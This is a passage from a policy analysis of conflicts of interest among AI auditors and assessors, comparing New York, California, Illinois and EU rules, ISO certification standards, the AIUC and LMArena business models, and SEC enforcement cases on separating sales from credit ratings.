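The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined an independent auditor in its rules as a person or group capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything within the audit's scope. Anyone who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool is ineligible. So is anyone who, at any point during the audit, works for the tool's vendor or an employer that wants to use it, or has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either. The department's first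 draft, in September 2022, excluded only people involved in using or developing the tool, which could have let another department of the same vendor do the audit.

The final definition still leaves gaps. The bar on past involvement with the tool has no time limit, but the bars on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit. Someone who marketed a different tool for the vendor could leave that job one week and audit the vendor's hiring tool the next. The rules do not mention contingent fees or auditor rotation, and they do not set up a register of auditors.

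Studies of the law mostly found little visible compliance by employers. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The number of violations is unknown because an employer can decide for itself that its tool falls outside the law, without explaining why.

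A December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to the city's helpline, operators failed to route three-quarters of them correctly. This is discouraging for California, where the agency's power to investigate an auditor also depends on someone making a report. Job applicants seldom know that an algorithm has ranked them, let alone who audited it.

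Neither review measured whether the auditors were independent. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. They concluded that the law did not make clear who counts as an independent auditor, and that people working under it disagreed widely about which auditors were legitimate. Auditors, vendors and employers had largely decided this among themselves. The interviews cannot show how often this led to lenient audits, but they suggest that a definition of independence has little effect if nobody outside the transaction applies it.

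### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the accord commits the companies to independent audits and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

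Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objected that the accord's audit commitment calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One might even hire the firm that helped design the controls under review.

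Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would benefit if developers had to hire firms with those credentials. The remedies therefore warrant more scepticism than the description of the gap.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that the six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) would hire external safety auditors by 31 December. They set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, so they will choose their auditors before the control standards are due. Any signatory subject to the Illinois law could keep the same auditor for 2028 only if the relationship also passed that law's test.

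### Whether to regulate auditors yet

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, made the fullest published case against AB 1405. It argued that different risks call for different kinds of accountability and that an outside audit is not always the right kind. It also warned that if the state builds a general framework for auditors before legislators have identified the problem, they may end up requiring audits because auditors are available. BSA was right about the sequence, since the Assembly's analysis acknowledged that California had not yet enacted any of the independent audit requirements proposed in earlier bills.

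BSA also called the field immature, saying it lacked comprehensive standards for AI audits, a robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources to carry audits out. It preferred more established tools such as impact assessments, in which a company documents the likely effects of its own system. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet, TechCA and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed the bill too. The state expected running costs of $5 million to $10 million a year.

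Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the field's immaturity. Anthropic, a likely client of such auditors, argued that designating auditors would help create a supply of qualified ones. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, expected many companies to need help finding an auditor once new risk assessment rules took effect. Omidyar Network (2026) backed AB 1405 and SB 813 as complementary measures. A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, also supported AB 1405, though registration would cost it money as well as bring it business. Bauer-Kahan argued that well-structured audits find risks and build public trust, as financial audits do in capital markets.

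BSA's point about immaturity is a good reason to hesitate before making audits compulsory. If nobody agrees on how to audit a frontier developer, requiring audits by law may produce expensive reports that readers cannot compare. The same point is a much weaker reason to delay rules on independence. A ban on contingent fees does not depend on how an auditor measures deception in a model, and BSA itself complained about the lack of rules for auditors' conduct. Rules on job moves and side contracts are harder to judge, because in a field this small they could exclude people who are hard to replace.

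Both sides can cite New York's experience. The city's audit requirement was loosely defined, which led to disputes about who counted as an auditor, much as BSA might have predicted. But employers had little reason to fear being caught, so the city never really tested whether a clear and enforced definition would work. California has given itself until 2029 to write further independence standards, which AB 1405 lets the agency adopt.

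### The legal tests compared

The White House accord is not in this table because, according to Desai, it sets no test of independence. "None" means that the law has no express rule, though a general duty may still apply.

| Law | Financial interest | Contingent fees | Other services | Job moves | Rotation | Disclosure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Banned both ways, but undefined | Banned | None | None | None | Conflicts appear in the published report, subject to redaction | Attorney General, who can penalise the developer |
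| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Assessor must manage it | Banned | None | None | None | Yearly report to the state on changes in funding and governance | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Banned if likely to impair independence | None | No auditing of one's own work | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for some former staff of the client | None | Public registry, but no duty to disclose conflicts | Government Operations Agency; Board of Accountancy for accountants |
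| EU AI Act, Article 31 (since August 2025) | Must be independent of the provider, its competitors and others with an economic interest | None | No conflicting consultancy; no design or marketing of high-risk AI | None | None | None to the public | National authorities |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Conflicts of interest banned | Banned | Related services banned for 12 months before and after | None | After ten consecutive years | Declaration of interests in the report | European Commission and national regulators |
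| New York City Local Law 144 (since 2023) | Direct or material indirect interest banned during the audit | None | No past role in using, developing or distributing the tool | No employment with the vendor or employer during the audit | None | Summary of results only | City consumer and worker protection department |

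## Deciding which services one assessor may sell

Most laws on AI audits leave someone to judge whether a consulting contract compromises an audit. Certifiers have less discretion because ISO's standards bar them from selling specific services. Assessors outside the ISO system largely decide for themselves which services to sell together.

### What ISO bars certifiers from selling

The ban on consultancy covers taking any part in setting up, implementing or maintaining a management system. European Accreditation's *Question 41.1 Impartiality, Cl. 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* gives the example of preparing manuals or procedures. A certifier may not offer such consultancy to anyone, even a company it will never certify. The ban also applies to the rest of the certifier's legal entity and to any other entity under its "organizational control". According to NABCB's checklist, the certifier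 has such control if it owns most of the other entity, holds most of its board seats, or has documented authority over it within a corporate network.

A certifier therefore cannot avoid the ban by setting up a consulting subsidiary. But the definition covers only companies that the certifier controls, so a separate parent company may sell consultancy, as may a sister company over which the certifier has no authority. If either has advised a client, the certifier should wait at least two years after the advice ended before certifying that client's system.

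ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the same gap for internal audits, the checks a company makes on its own management system. A certifier may not offer them to its certified clients, and if it has carried them out for a company, it should not certify that company for two years. Individuals who have advised a client on its management system, even as managers, should also take no part in its certification for two years. Two years is twice the gap in the EU's Digital Services Act. The standard describes each two-year wait as a "recognized mitigation", so a certifier could in principle propose another safeguard if it could persuade its accreditation body.

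The ban on joint marketing applies even to firms that have no common owner, so a certifier and an unrelated consultancy could not sell advice and a certificate as a package.

### The extra rules for AI

ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from consulting for their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems related to AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It gives the example of a certifier serving as a client's external data protection officer. Without this rule, a certifier might argue that the job is unrelated to the AI management system it is certifying.

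The standard also lists which activities create a conflict of interest and which do not. Suppose the company that sells software for ranking job applicants has applied for a certificate and asks its certifier for extra help.

| Request | Permitted? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A short check of whether it is ready for the audit | Yes | The only purpose is to settle the scope and the client's readiness |
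| A trial audit followed by a list of improvements | No | It takes the form of an audit and leads to advice |
| An internal audit sold as an "inspection" | No | Renaming an internal audit does not change the rule |
| Places on a public course about AI management systems | Yes | The lecturer gives only generic, publicly available information |
| The same course, taught privately for its staff | Not under the training exemption | The exemption excludes in-house and client-specific training |
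| A comment that it could monitor its model better after release | Yes | Auditors may identify opportunities for improvement |
| Advice to retest the model monthly with a particular tool | No | This is a specific solution |

The readiness check is the hardest to police. Stage 1 of the formal audit already gives the client a list of concerns that could become nonconformities in stage 2. A company that learns it has no impact assessment for its ranking model hardly needs to be told the remedy. The certifier can describe what is missing, but it must not explain how to supply it. It also may not use the check to justify a shorter audit, which removes one of the best arguments for selling a longer and more expensive check.

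Public training can become consultancy without anyone planning it. If everyone on a course works for the same company, they will soon ask about its own model. The lecturer can explain what ISO/IEC 42001 requires of any company, but an opinion on how this company should test for bias would be consultancy.

Auditors may explain a finding or clarify a requirement, but they may not suggest a fix, even when they know a good one. They also may not record a nonconformity as an opportunity for improvement, so relabelling the problem doesn't get around the rule. The restriction keeps auditors from judging their own advice, but the client may end up paying a consultant to work out something the auditor already knew.

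The lists do not mention technical testing. A certifier with its own security team might want to attack a client's chatbot for a fee and report the weaknesses it finds. Reporting only the results might be acceptable, but clients usually expect suggested fixes from such a test, and the certifier must not recommend specific solutions for AI systems. If its auditors later relied on the results as evidence, they would also be judging their colleagues' work.

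Certifiers cannot easily get this expertise from another company either. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids outsourcing audits to management-system consultancies, and ISO/IEC 42006 forbids all outsourcing for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A certifier may still contract individual auditors and technical experts. Experts who are not serving as auditors can advise the team, but an auditor must accompany them. A certifier that lacks machine-learning specialists therefore has to recruit them one at a time, and many candidates also work as consultants.

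### Divisions, sister companies and full separation

Another standard, ISO/IEC 17020, deals more directly with corporate structure. It covers inspection bodies, which examine items such as products or installations against requirements. The 2012 edition divided them into three types. Type A bodies were independent of everyone involved with the item. Type B bodies were in-house units that inspected only for their own organisation. Type C bodies belonged to organisations involved with the item but could also serve outsiders.

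The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 merges types B and C into "type non-A", which European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards* describes as reducing ambiguity. The edition was published on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to switch, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition* by UKAS, the UK's accreditation body. Both sets of labels will therefore be in use until 2029.

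NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), written by Australia's accreditation body, sets out the new independence rules for inspection bodies. A type A body may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or competing ones, and it may not belong to a legal entity that does. It may share an owner or directors with a separate company that does these things only if they cannot influence the outcome of an inspection. The same condition applies if the two companies report to the same senior manager, or if a contract gives one authority over the other.

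A type non-A body can belong to the company that makes the item, provided the company adequately separates responsibility for inspection from its other activities. The same person may not make and inspect the same item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and it does not compromise the results. A body can be type A for some inspections and type non-A for others.

These types do not apply to ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, but AI assessors could borrow the tests. The ISO/IEC 17021-1 test is whether the certifier controls a consultancy, while the type A test is whether an inspection body's owners or sister companies can affect its results. A certifier would therefore fail the type A test if its parent company pressed it to help a consulting client. The test would not remove the pressure from fees, because a type A body can still earn all its income from the companies it inspects.

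The cheapest structure is one company with separate divisions. PwC UK (2025) did this when it launched independent assurance over AI controls, which it described as "distinct from" its existing advice on AI risks. Such divisions can share a brand, an office and scarce specialists, but they also share owners, who profit when either division pleases a client. ISO would not let a certifier sell management-system advice in this way, but accounting firms do much of their AI assurance under their own profession's standards.

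Sister companies have their own accounts and directors, so the group pays for some overheads twice. It also loses business through the two-year gap. If the consultancy advises 30 companies that would each have paid the certifier $50,000 a year, the group loses up to $3 million in certification fees over those two years. The group's owner might then press the certifier to argue for a shorter gap.

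Full separation, with no common owner, removes the shared profit but can leave the assessor more dependent on each client. The hypothetical certifier described earlier earned $2 million a year, including $600,000 from one client. If it belonged to a firm that also earned $8 million from consulting for other companies, losing that client would reduce the firm's revenue by 6%. On its own, the certifier would lose 30%. But if the consulting customers are also audit clients, consulting makes the firm more dependent on them, because a dispute over one audit could end both contracts.

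### What happened when accounting firms tried it

Britain has tried the one-company structure on a large scale. After several big companies collapsed in the 2010s, the Competition and Markets Authority proposed in 2019 that the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) separate their audit practices from their other work. It worried that the much larger profits from tax and consulting were affecting auditors' incentives. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published principles for this "operational separation" in 2020, and the firms agreed to follow them. According to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024), all four met the 2024 deadline.

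The current principles are in the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024). Each firm has an audit board with an independent chair and a majority of independent members, called audit non-executives. A committee of only these non-executives oversees the pay and promotion of audit partners. Audit work must bring in at least 75% of the audit practice's revenue. The practice pays the rest of the firm arm's-length prices for specialist help and receives no fee for introducing business to it. Partners and staff may not have incentives to pass sales to other parts of the firm. The practice produces its own profit and loss account.

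This was milder than the original proposal, which would have ended profit-sharing between audit and the rest of the firm. The FRC prohibits only a "material, structural cross subsidy" between them, and the partners still belong to one firm. Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) criticised the regulator for not requiring a full split.

The firms told CPIA, a British organisation that works on audit policy, that the change had been expensive. CPIA's *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) gives no figures, but reports that the hardest decisions were which tax and valuation specialists to move into the audit practice and what to charge for help from the others, which had not previously needed a formal price. The arrangement let auditors keep reasonably ready access to the specialists, but firms doubted that smaller competitors could afford all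 of it.

CPIA concludes that separation has achieved its own aims, but bases this largely on evidence from the firms and their non-executives. Some of the non-executives warned against overstating their influence, because the executives who run the audit practices keep much of the responsibility for culture and quality.

The regulator's findings are favourable too, though it has reduced its checks. In July 2026, the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) judged all four firms "materially compliant" with the principles for their 2025 financial years. The FRC had fully assessed only two of them and accepted written attestations from the others, as part of a trial in which the firms alternate between the two methods.

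Audit quality has risen over the same period. At each of the four firms, at least 89% of the audits that the FRC inspected in 2025/26 needed no more than limited improvements. At EY the share rose from 65% in 2021/22 to 90%, and at Deloitte from 82% to 90%, although the FRC inspected only 17 to 20 audits a year at each.

Separation may have contributed, but its effect cannot be measured from these figures because the firms also invested heavily in quality and adopted a new quality-management standard. Two of the Big Four's smaller rivals, which did not have to separate, give no clear comparison. Forvis Mazars improved over the same five years, while BDO reached only 50% in 2025/26.

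Some conflicts of interest remained after the separation. EY reported severe deficiencies in auditor rotation and in the handling of a whistleblowing report. Across all firms, 36% of inspections that looked at ethics and independence produced findings, down from 53% a year earlier.

The FRC found a weakness in how Deloitte ensured that members of its international network obtained UK approval for non-audit services. Deloitte had recognised the risk but had not established whether its existing controls worked. An AI assessor with foreign affiliates could have the same problem, because a firewall in one country doesn't stop an affiliate elsewhere from selling advice to the same client.

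The arrangement also remains dependent on the firms' consent. The FRC had expected legal powers to enforce it, and the government had planned a reserve power to order a full structural split, but ministers dropped the legislation in January 2026.

EY had meanwhile tried to split itself up worldwide. Its plan, Project Everest, would have spun off its consulting business and much of its tax practice into a public company, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Cancels Split of Audit, Consulting Units After Talks Fail* (2023). Regulators had raised concerns about conflicts of interest, but EY also had a commercial motive. As Consultancy.eu's *EY calls off global audit and consulting split* (2023) explains, the consulting business could have sold to large companies that were off limits while it was part of EY.

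EY abandoned the plan in April 2023 after its American firm refused to take part. The Irish Times' *EY scraps break-up plan after months of internal dissent* (2023) reported that the American leaders objected to splitting the tax business and doubted that the remaining firm would have enough money to maintain audit quality. Falling valuations and rising debt costs had also disrupted the financial projections. Estimates of what the plan cost range from more than $100 million in CFO Dive to more than $600 million in The Consulting Report.

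AI assessors may face the problem raised in the dispute over tax staff. Financial auditors need tax specialists to check a company's tax figures, and AI auditors need engineers who can attack and measure models. Those engineers may bring in most of their revenue by advising developers. An assessor that gave up advisory work could lose the engineers it needs for good audits, unless it could charge enough for assessments to keep them.

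### AIUC: a standard, tests, certificates and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines more roles than ISO would allow a certifier. It says, in a description published by Schellman, that it provides "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents". Its standard, AIUC-1, covers the security, safety and reliability of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE.

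The Cloud Security Alliance describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first gathers the client's policies, technical documentation and safeguards for a gap assessment, then works with the client to fix the gaps. After that, according to Schellman, AIUC tests the system for problems such as data leakage and harmful outputs, and an outside firm such as Schellman carries out the full audit.

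The same company helps the client prepare and then runs the technical tests, so a poor result could reflect badly on its own earlier work. Under ISO/IEC 42006, helping with the repairs would probably count as forbidden advice, but that standard does not apply here because AIUC-1 is a different one.

AIUC's commercial interests continue after certification. LRQA, which offers services connected with the standard, writes that certification "unlocked" an insurance policy for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the AI security vendor Mindgard, reports that AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer, including some contingent commission. Ordinary commission gives AIUC a reason to certify more clients. Contingent commission could give it a reason to be more selective if payment depends on keeping claims low, but the strength of that incentive depends on the terms.

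Mindgard quotes Mike Kim, head of an AI governance consultancy, who wants buyers to understand that the certifier and the insurer are "the same entity". It also cites security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that combining the two roles creates a conflict of interest at every stage, however AIUC structures the insurance. Mindgard still calls AIUC-1 a substantive and well-thought-out standard.

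The main structural safeguard is the outside auditor. Schellman says it is only an independent assessor, not a consultant, and that "no upselling or conflicts of interest" affect its conclusions. AIUC also cites a consortium of more than 60 security leaders behind the standard, and certified companies face new adversarial tests every quarter.

These safeguards do not protect the technical tests from conflicts of interest. Even if Schellman is completely independent of AIUC's advice, it may still have to rely on tests that AIUC ran. The client also chooses its auditor, so the audit remains under the usual commercial pressure. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, has argued that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Buyers could reasonably apply that standard to AIUC. The arrangement would be stronger if one company helped with repairs and another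 ran the tests.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has joined AIUC in an offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination of the client's security controls. Desai calls it a promising step, though Schellman sells both kinds of work. The accountants who carry out SOC 2 examinations must follow their profession's independence rules, but those rules do not make AIUC an independent tester. The AICPA, which writes many of the rules, also now has its name on a product its members will sell. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the offering is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, so it has little record to judge.

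### LMArena: ranking the customers

LMArena publishes rankings of AI models and sells evaluations to companies that make them. Visitors to its site enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and LMArena bases its rankings on these votes. It grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company in 2025 and launched its paid evaluation service that September.

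Criticism of the leaderboard began before the paid service. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and reveal only the scores they liked. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the lead-up to Llama 4's release. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, replying that its testing policy was public and open to all developers, and that a developer who submits fewer models than a rival has not been treated unfairly.

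Public voting is a useful safeguard because a salesperson at LMArena cannot directly move a customer up the table. But the company decides which models to include, how often each appears and what private testing to allow, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that such choices can affect the ranking. A developer who complains about these choices may now be a paying customer. LMArena could reduce the pressure to accommodate such customers by putting people with no sales responsibilities in charge of the leaderboard rules, and by publishing how many versions each developer tested.

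## Keeping sales staff out of testing and certification decisions

Even an assessor that sells only assessments needs staff to win and keep clients, and it has to stop them from influencing the results. ISO's rules keep auditors out of the certification decision but leave many of the other safeguards to each certifier. American law goes further for credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, much as AI developers pay for their own audits. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has published detailed accounts of what happened when agencies failed to keep sales separate from ratings.

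### Rule 17g-5

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress ordered the SEC to write rules that would stop sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings. In response, the SEC added paragraph (c)(8) to Rule 17g-5, its rule on conflicts of interest, in 2014. The paragraph took effect in June 2015.

Under Rule 17g-5, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a credit rating agency may take fees from the company whose bonds it rates if it discloses this and follows written procedures for managing the conflict. The rule prohibits some other conflicts outright, such as issuing a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. Under the same limit, the hypothetical certifier described earlier, which earns 30% of its revenue from one client, would have to stop certifying that client.

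Paragraph (c)(8) outright prohibits an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating if anyone who helps to determine or monitor it also takes part in sales or marketing, or "is influenced by sales or marketing considerations". The same applies to anyone who develops or approves the agency's rating methods. An equivalent rule for AI would cover the people who write a test and set its pass mark as well as those who run it.

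The SEC's original proposal only barred people from doing both sales and ratings work. According to the SEC, several commenters objected that managers could still put improper pressure on analysts. One wanted to bar managers from punishing analysts when clients complained about their ratings. The final rule also bans sales considerations from influencing ratings, which covers this kind of pressure.

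A credit rating agency can be in breach if a salesperson tries to influence a rating, even if the rating stays the same. Congress reserved the heaviest sanctions, suspending or revoking an agency's registration, for violations that affected a rating. It also told the SEC to allow exceptions for small agencies where separating sales from ratings would not be appropriate.

### Morningstar: a missing barrier

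Morningstar Credit Ratings was the first agency charged under paragraph (c)(8), according to the law firm King & Spalding. It was trying to expand into unusual asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from assets such as aircraft leases. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Morningstar Credit Ratings, LLC* (2020), Morningstar's business development director told analysts to find potential clients, arrange sales meetings and offer early indications of a rating.

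In July 2015 the director could not attend an event at the office of a company he was pursuing, so he sent an analyst. Afterwards he emailed to ask, "Anything coming out of it for us?" The analyst had met the company's chief executive and that Monday sent the executive a sales pitch, copying the director.

Another analyst sought business from a bond issuer with a call and follow-up messages. When the issuer stopped replying, the analyst published a commentary on its bonds, saying Morningstar would rate them higher than other agencies. The analyst sent the commentary to the issuer the same day and asked for a meeting. Morningstar eventually won work from the issuer.

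The analysts did this sales work openly. The director kept and regularly circulated a spreadsheet, the "contact log", that named analysts as the lead on more than 45 prospective clients. Senior managers received reports on this work, and analysts cited it in their self-evaluations.

Morningstar had an "Analytical Firewall Policy", but it and the firm's code of conduct barred analysts only from discussing fees and negotiating terms, so an analyst could follow both and still break the law. The SEC did not find that any rating was too high. Morningstar settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, paid $3.5 million and withdrew the affected ratings. It also agreed to train its staff and have them certify each year that they had not done both sales and ratings work.

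### S&P: a barrier that staff crossed

S&P Global Ratings had a much stronger policy, which required compliance staff to "chaperone" certain contacts between commercial employees and analysts by reading emails before passing them on and listening in on calls. The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) describes how the policy failed over several days in August 2017.

An issuer had hired S&P to rate bonds backed by large home loans. S&P had not rated a deal of this type for over two years, and one commercial employee called it a "big win". S&P's criteria required a minimum cushion against losses for AAA, the top rating. An analyst mistakenly put that minimum at 0.60% instead of 0.75%. The deal offered 0.65%, so it appeared to meet the requirement until the analysts corrected the error.

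| August 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 August | The analysts told the issuer about the error. The issuer told commercial staff that it would drop S&P and end the relationship if the ratings changed. Commercial staff emailed the analysts that the issuer had to decide by the next day. A compliance official deleted a sentence about "major ramifications" for S&P's business, but another official sent the analysts the full email. The two sides also spoke by phone at about 10 p.m. |
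| 5–6 August | An analyst asked S&P's criteria group, which interprets its rating rules, how to treat a payment feature that might supply the missing 0.10 percentage points. A commercial employee emailed the same adviser to stress the importance of a quick answer. |
| 7 August | The analysts told the issuer that S&P could give the AAA rating, and confirmed this in writing. |
| 8 August | After internal discussions, an analyst withdrew that assurance. The issuer threatened to sue. While the analysts tested economic scenarios that evening, S&P's chief credit officer asked whether they "ran a scenario to find the 10". |
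| 9 August | A commercial employee pressed the analysts to update the issuer. One compliance official deleted a remark about the sensitivity of the deal, and another again sent the full text. The rating committee approved the AAA rating unanimously, shortly before the issuer set the bonds' price. |

S&P's compliance staff had chaperoned every contact between the commercial employees and the analysts. Redactions failed twice, but the SEC also objected to the number, urgency and timing of the messages. Combined with the messages' content, these factors had made the commercial employees participants in the rating process. S&P's procedures did not adequately address repeated messages that were each properly chaperoned.

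The rating itself may have been defensible. An internal risk group disagreed with how the analysts had used their judgement, because the analysts had assumed a worse economy for the payment feature than for another part of the same rating, but the group found no breach of S&P's criteria. S&P then added people who had not worked on the deal to the final committee, which heard the objections and approved the rating unanimously. By then the issuer had priced the bonds, so refusing the rating would have been very awkward.

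S&P self-reported the case to the SEC, paid a $2.5 million penalty and agreed to withdraw the ratings. S&P Global (2022) stressed that it had settled without admitting or denying the allegations. S&P's revised policy bans all contact between commercial staff and analysts about a new rating from the start of the analysis until the rating is released. The only exception is chaperoned contact with certain senior analytical managers.

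Morningstar largely lacked a barrier between analysts and sales, so reading its policy would have revealed the problem. S&P's policy looked sound, and many of the individual messages were probably harmless, so someone would have had to read five days of them together to see the pressure. Morningstar needed to ban analysts from sales work, while S&P needed to close a channel that its rules had allowed. The size of the penalties is a poor guide to which failure was worse, because the SEC took S&P's cooperation and remedial steps into account.

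### Reporting lines, audit time and staffing

An audit manager who reports to the sales director will hear about lost clients when they discuss budgets. Separate reporting lines stop the sales director from controlling the audit manager's budget, workload or pay. The clauses in NABCB's checklist require certifiers to document their lines of authority and organise their work to safeguard impartiality, but none expressly requires sales and audit staff to have different managers.

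Even when sales and certification staff have separate reporting lines, both lines lead to the chief executive, who may worry about losing a client as much as any salesperson does. When it adopted paragraph (c)(8), the SEC warned that managers outside sales might press analysts to protect market share. Such pressure can sound like ordinary technical interest, as the chief credit officer's question at S&P might have, whatever its purpose. The audit manager therefore needs direct access to board members who have no sales responsibilities. Those members should also approve the manager's pay and any dismissal, much as independent non-executives oversee the pay of audit partners at Britain's Big Four.

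Sales staff can safely quote a daily rate from a price list, but technical staff should set the number of days. Otherwise a salesperson can win a contract by quoting six days for an audit that needs nine. The certifier must record the length of the audit and the reasons for it. Technical staff should also take the headcount and the list of AI systems from the client's formal application, not from a salesperson. Adding trainees doesn't make up for a shortage of time, because their hours do not count towards the required total.

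ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to schedule extra time, where needed, to evaluate how the client corrects each nonconformity. If a fixed price does not cover this time, every finding may mean unpaid work for the certifier. A manager who has already given the client a discount then has one more reason to want few findings.

The person who assigns auditors should work for the audit manager and take no suggestions from sales. This prevents an account manager from steering a nervous client towards a lenient auditor. But clients can still object to a named auditor. The clause that allows this does not define a "valid objection", so an account manager could help the client present its dislike of a strict auditor as a concern about the auditor's experience.

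Certifiers can limit clients' ability to avoid strict auditors by publishing the grounds on which a client may object to an auditor, such as the auditor's past job with a competitor, and by counting the objections to each auditor. If clients keep objecting to an auditor who reports more major nonconformities than colleagues do, the findings may well be the reason.

### What auditors hear from the sales side

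Auditors do not need to know what a client pays, when its contract ends or what else the sales team hopes to sell it. A certifier can keep this information in a database that auditors cannot open. Morningstar instead stored its contact log on a drive its analysts could use.

Hiding the figures makes it harder for an auditor to favour a valuable client, but auditors can often estimate a fee from the length of the audit, and everyone recognises a famous developer. In the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, auditors leaned towards a company simply because they were told it had hired them, even though no fee was at stake. Information barriers are probably most useful for withholding news that arrives during an audit, such as a client's threat to leave.

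S&P's experience suggests that logging contact between sales staff and auditors is not enough. From the time a certifier appoints the audit team until it makes the certification decision, sales staff should be able to pass on only practical information, such as dates and building access. They should send it to one coordinator, who records the sender, time and full text and can delete sentences or refuse to forward the message. Using a single coordinator prevents deleted text from reaching the auditors through a colleague. The same limits should apply to contact with people who interpret the standard or maintain the tests, since S&P's commercial staff also approached the criteria adviser.

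Staff can evade a log by talking in the corridor or using personal phones. Clients can also pressure auditors directly. S&P's issuer threatened to sue during a call with the analysts, which no internal firewall could have prevented. Auditors can at least record such threats and report them to someone outside the audit.

### Decisions, pay and reports of pressure

Clause 9.5.1.1 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 keeps auditors out of the certification decision, and clause 7.6.2 of ISO/IEC 17065:2012 has a similar rule for bodies that certify products. An auditor who has grown close to a client, or given in to a salesperson, therefore cannot grant the certificate alone. A certifier should add its own rule excluding anyone with sales duties or targets from the decision.

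This safeguard depends heavily on what the auditors put in the file. If an auditor has already changed a major nonconformity to a minor one, the decision-maker may never learn that it was major. The certifier can prevent this by keeping earlier versions and showing the decision-maker every change of grade. It must already record any clarification or extra information sought for the decision.

A manager can also replace a decision-maker who hesitates. To make this harder, the certifier can appoint decision-makers before the audit ends and require a compliance officer to approve any replacement.

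Pay and promotion can undo much of this separation. Auditors should not earn more when clients pass, renew or say they are satisfied. Removing a bonus is fairly simple, but managers can still reward commercial success through promotions and attractive assignments. Morningstar's analysts clearly expected their sales work to count in their favour. A profit-sharing scheme also gives every auditor a small stake in keeping clients.

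ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to use feedback from clients or the market when they monitor auditors. They can ask clients whether the auditor arrived on time and explained the findings clearly, but keep the answers out of pay reviews. Pay is better based on how well an auditor's work holds up when a colleague re-examines a sample of the evidence. Some bias may remain, since the type of pay made no significant difference in the experiments described earlier.

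Auditors also need a safe way to report pressure, especially when it comes from their own manager. When the SEC adopted the rating rules, it suggested letting staff report weaknesses in internal controls directly and confidentially to the board. One commenter wanted a committee of analysts to assess the controls, bypassing management entirely.

In a small audit team, a manager can easily guess who made a confidential complaint, so an independent board member should review any later dismissal, pay cut or unexplained loss of assignments. Whoever receives the complaint also needs the power to stop contact or pause the audit. At S&P, compliance staff were on the calls, but the pressure continued.

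### When the assessor has ten staff

Egan-Jones, another rating agency, shows how a written separation can fail when one person has too many roles. Sean Egan was its founder, sole owner, president and head of ratings. The agency's policies required a separate sales group to handle all business matters, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022).

In July 2019 a client complained about a late rating and threatened to leave. Egan told the relationship manager that the client was important, then called the client, promised the rating that day and said the manager was being replaced. At about 4.30 p.m. Egan and a senior analyst met as the voting members of a rating committee. The analyst abstained because essential information was missing. Another analyst replaced her at about 5.17 p.m., and four minutes later Egan and the new analyst approved a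 rating of BBB+.

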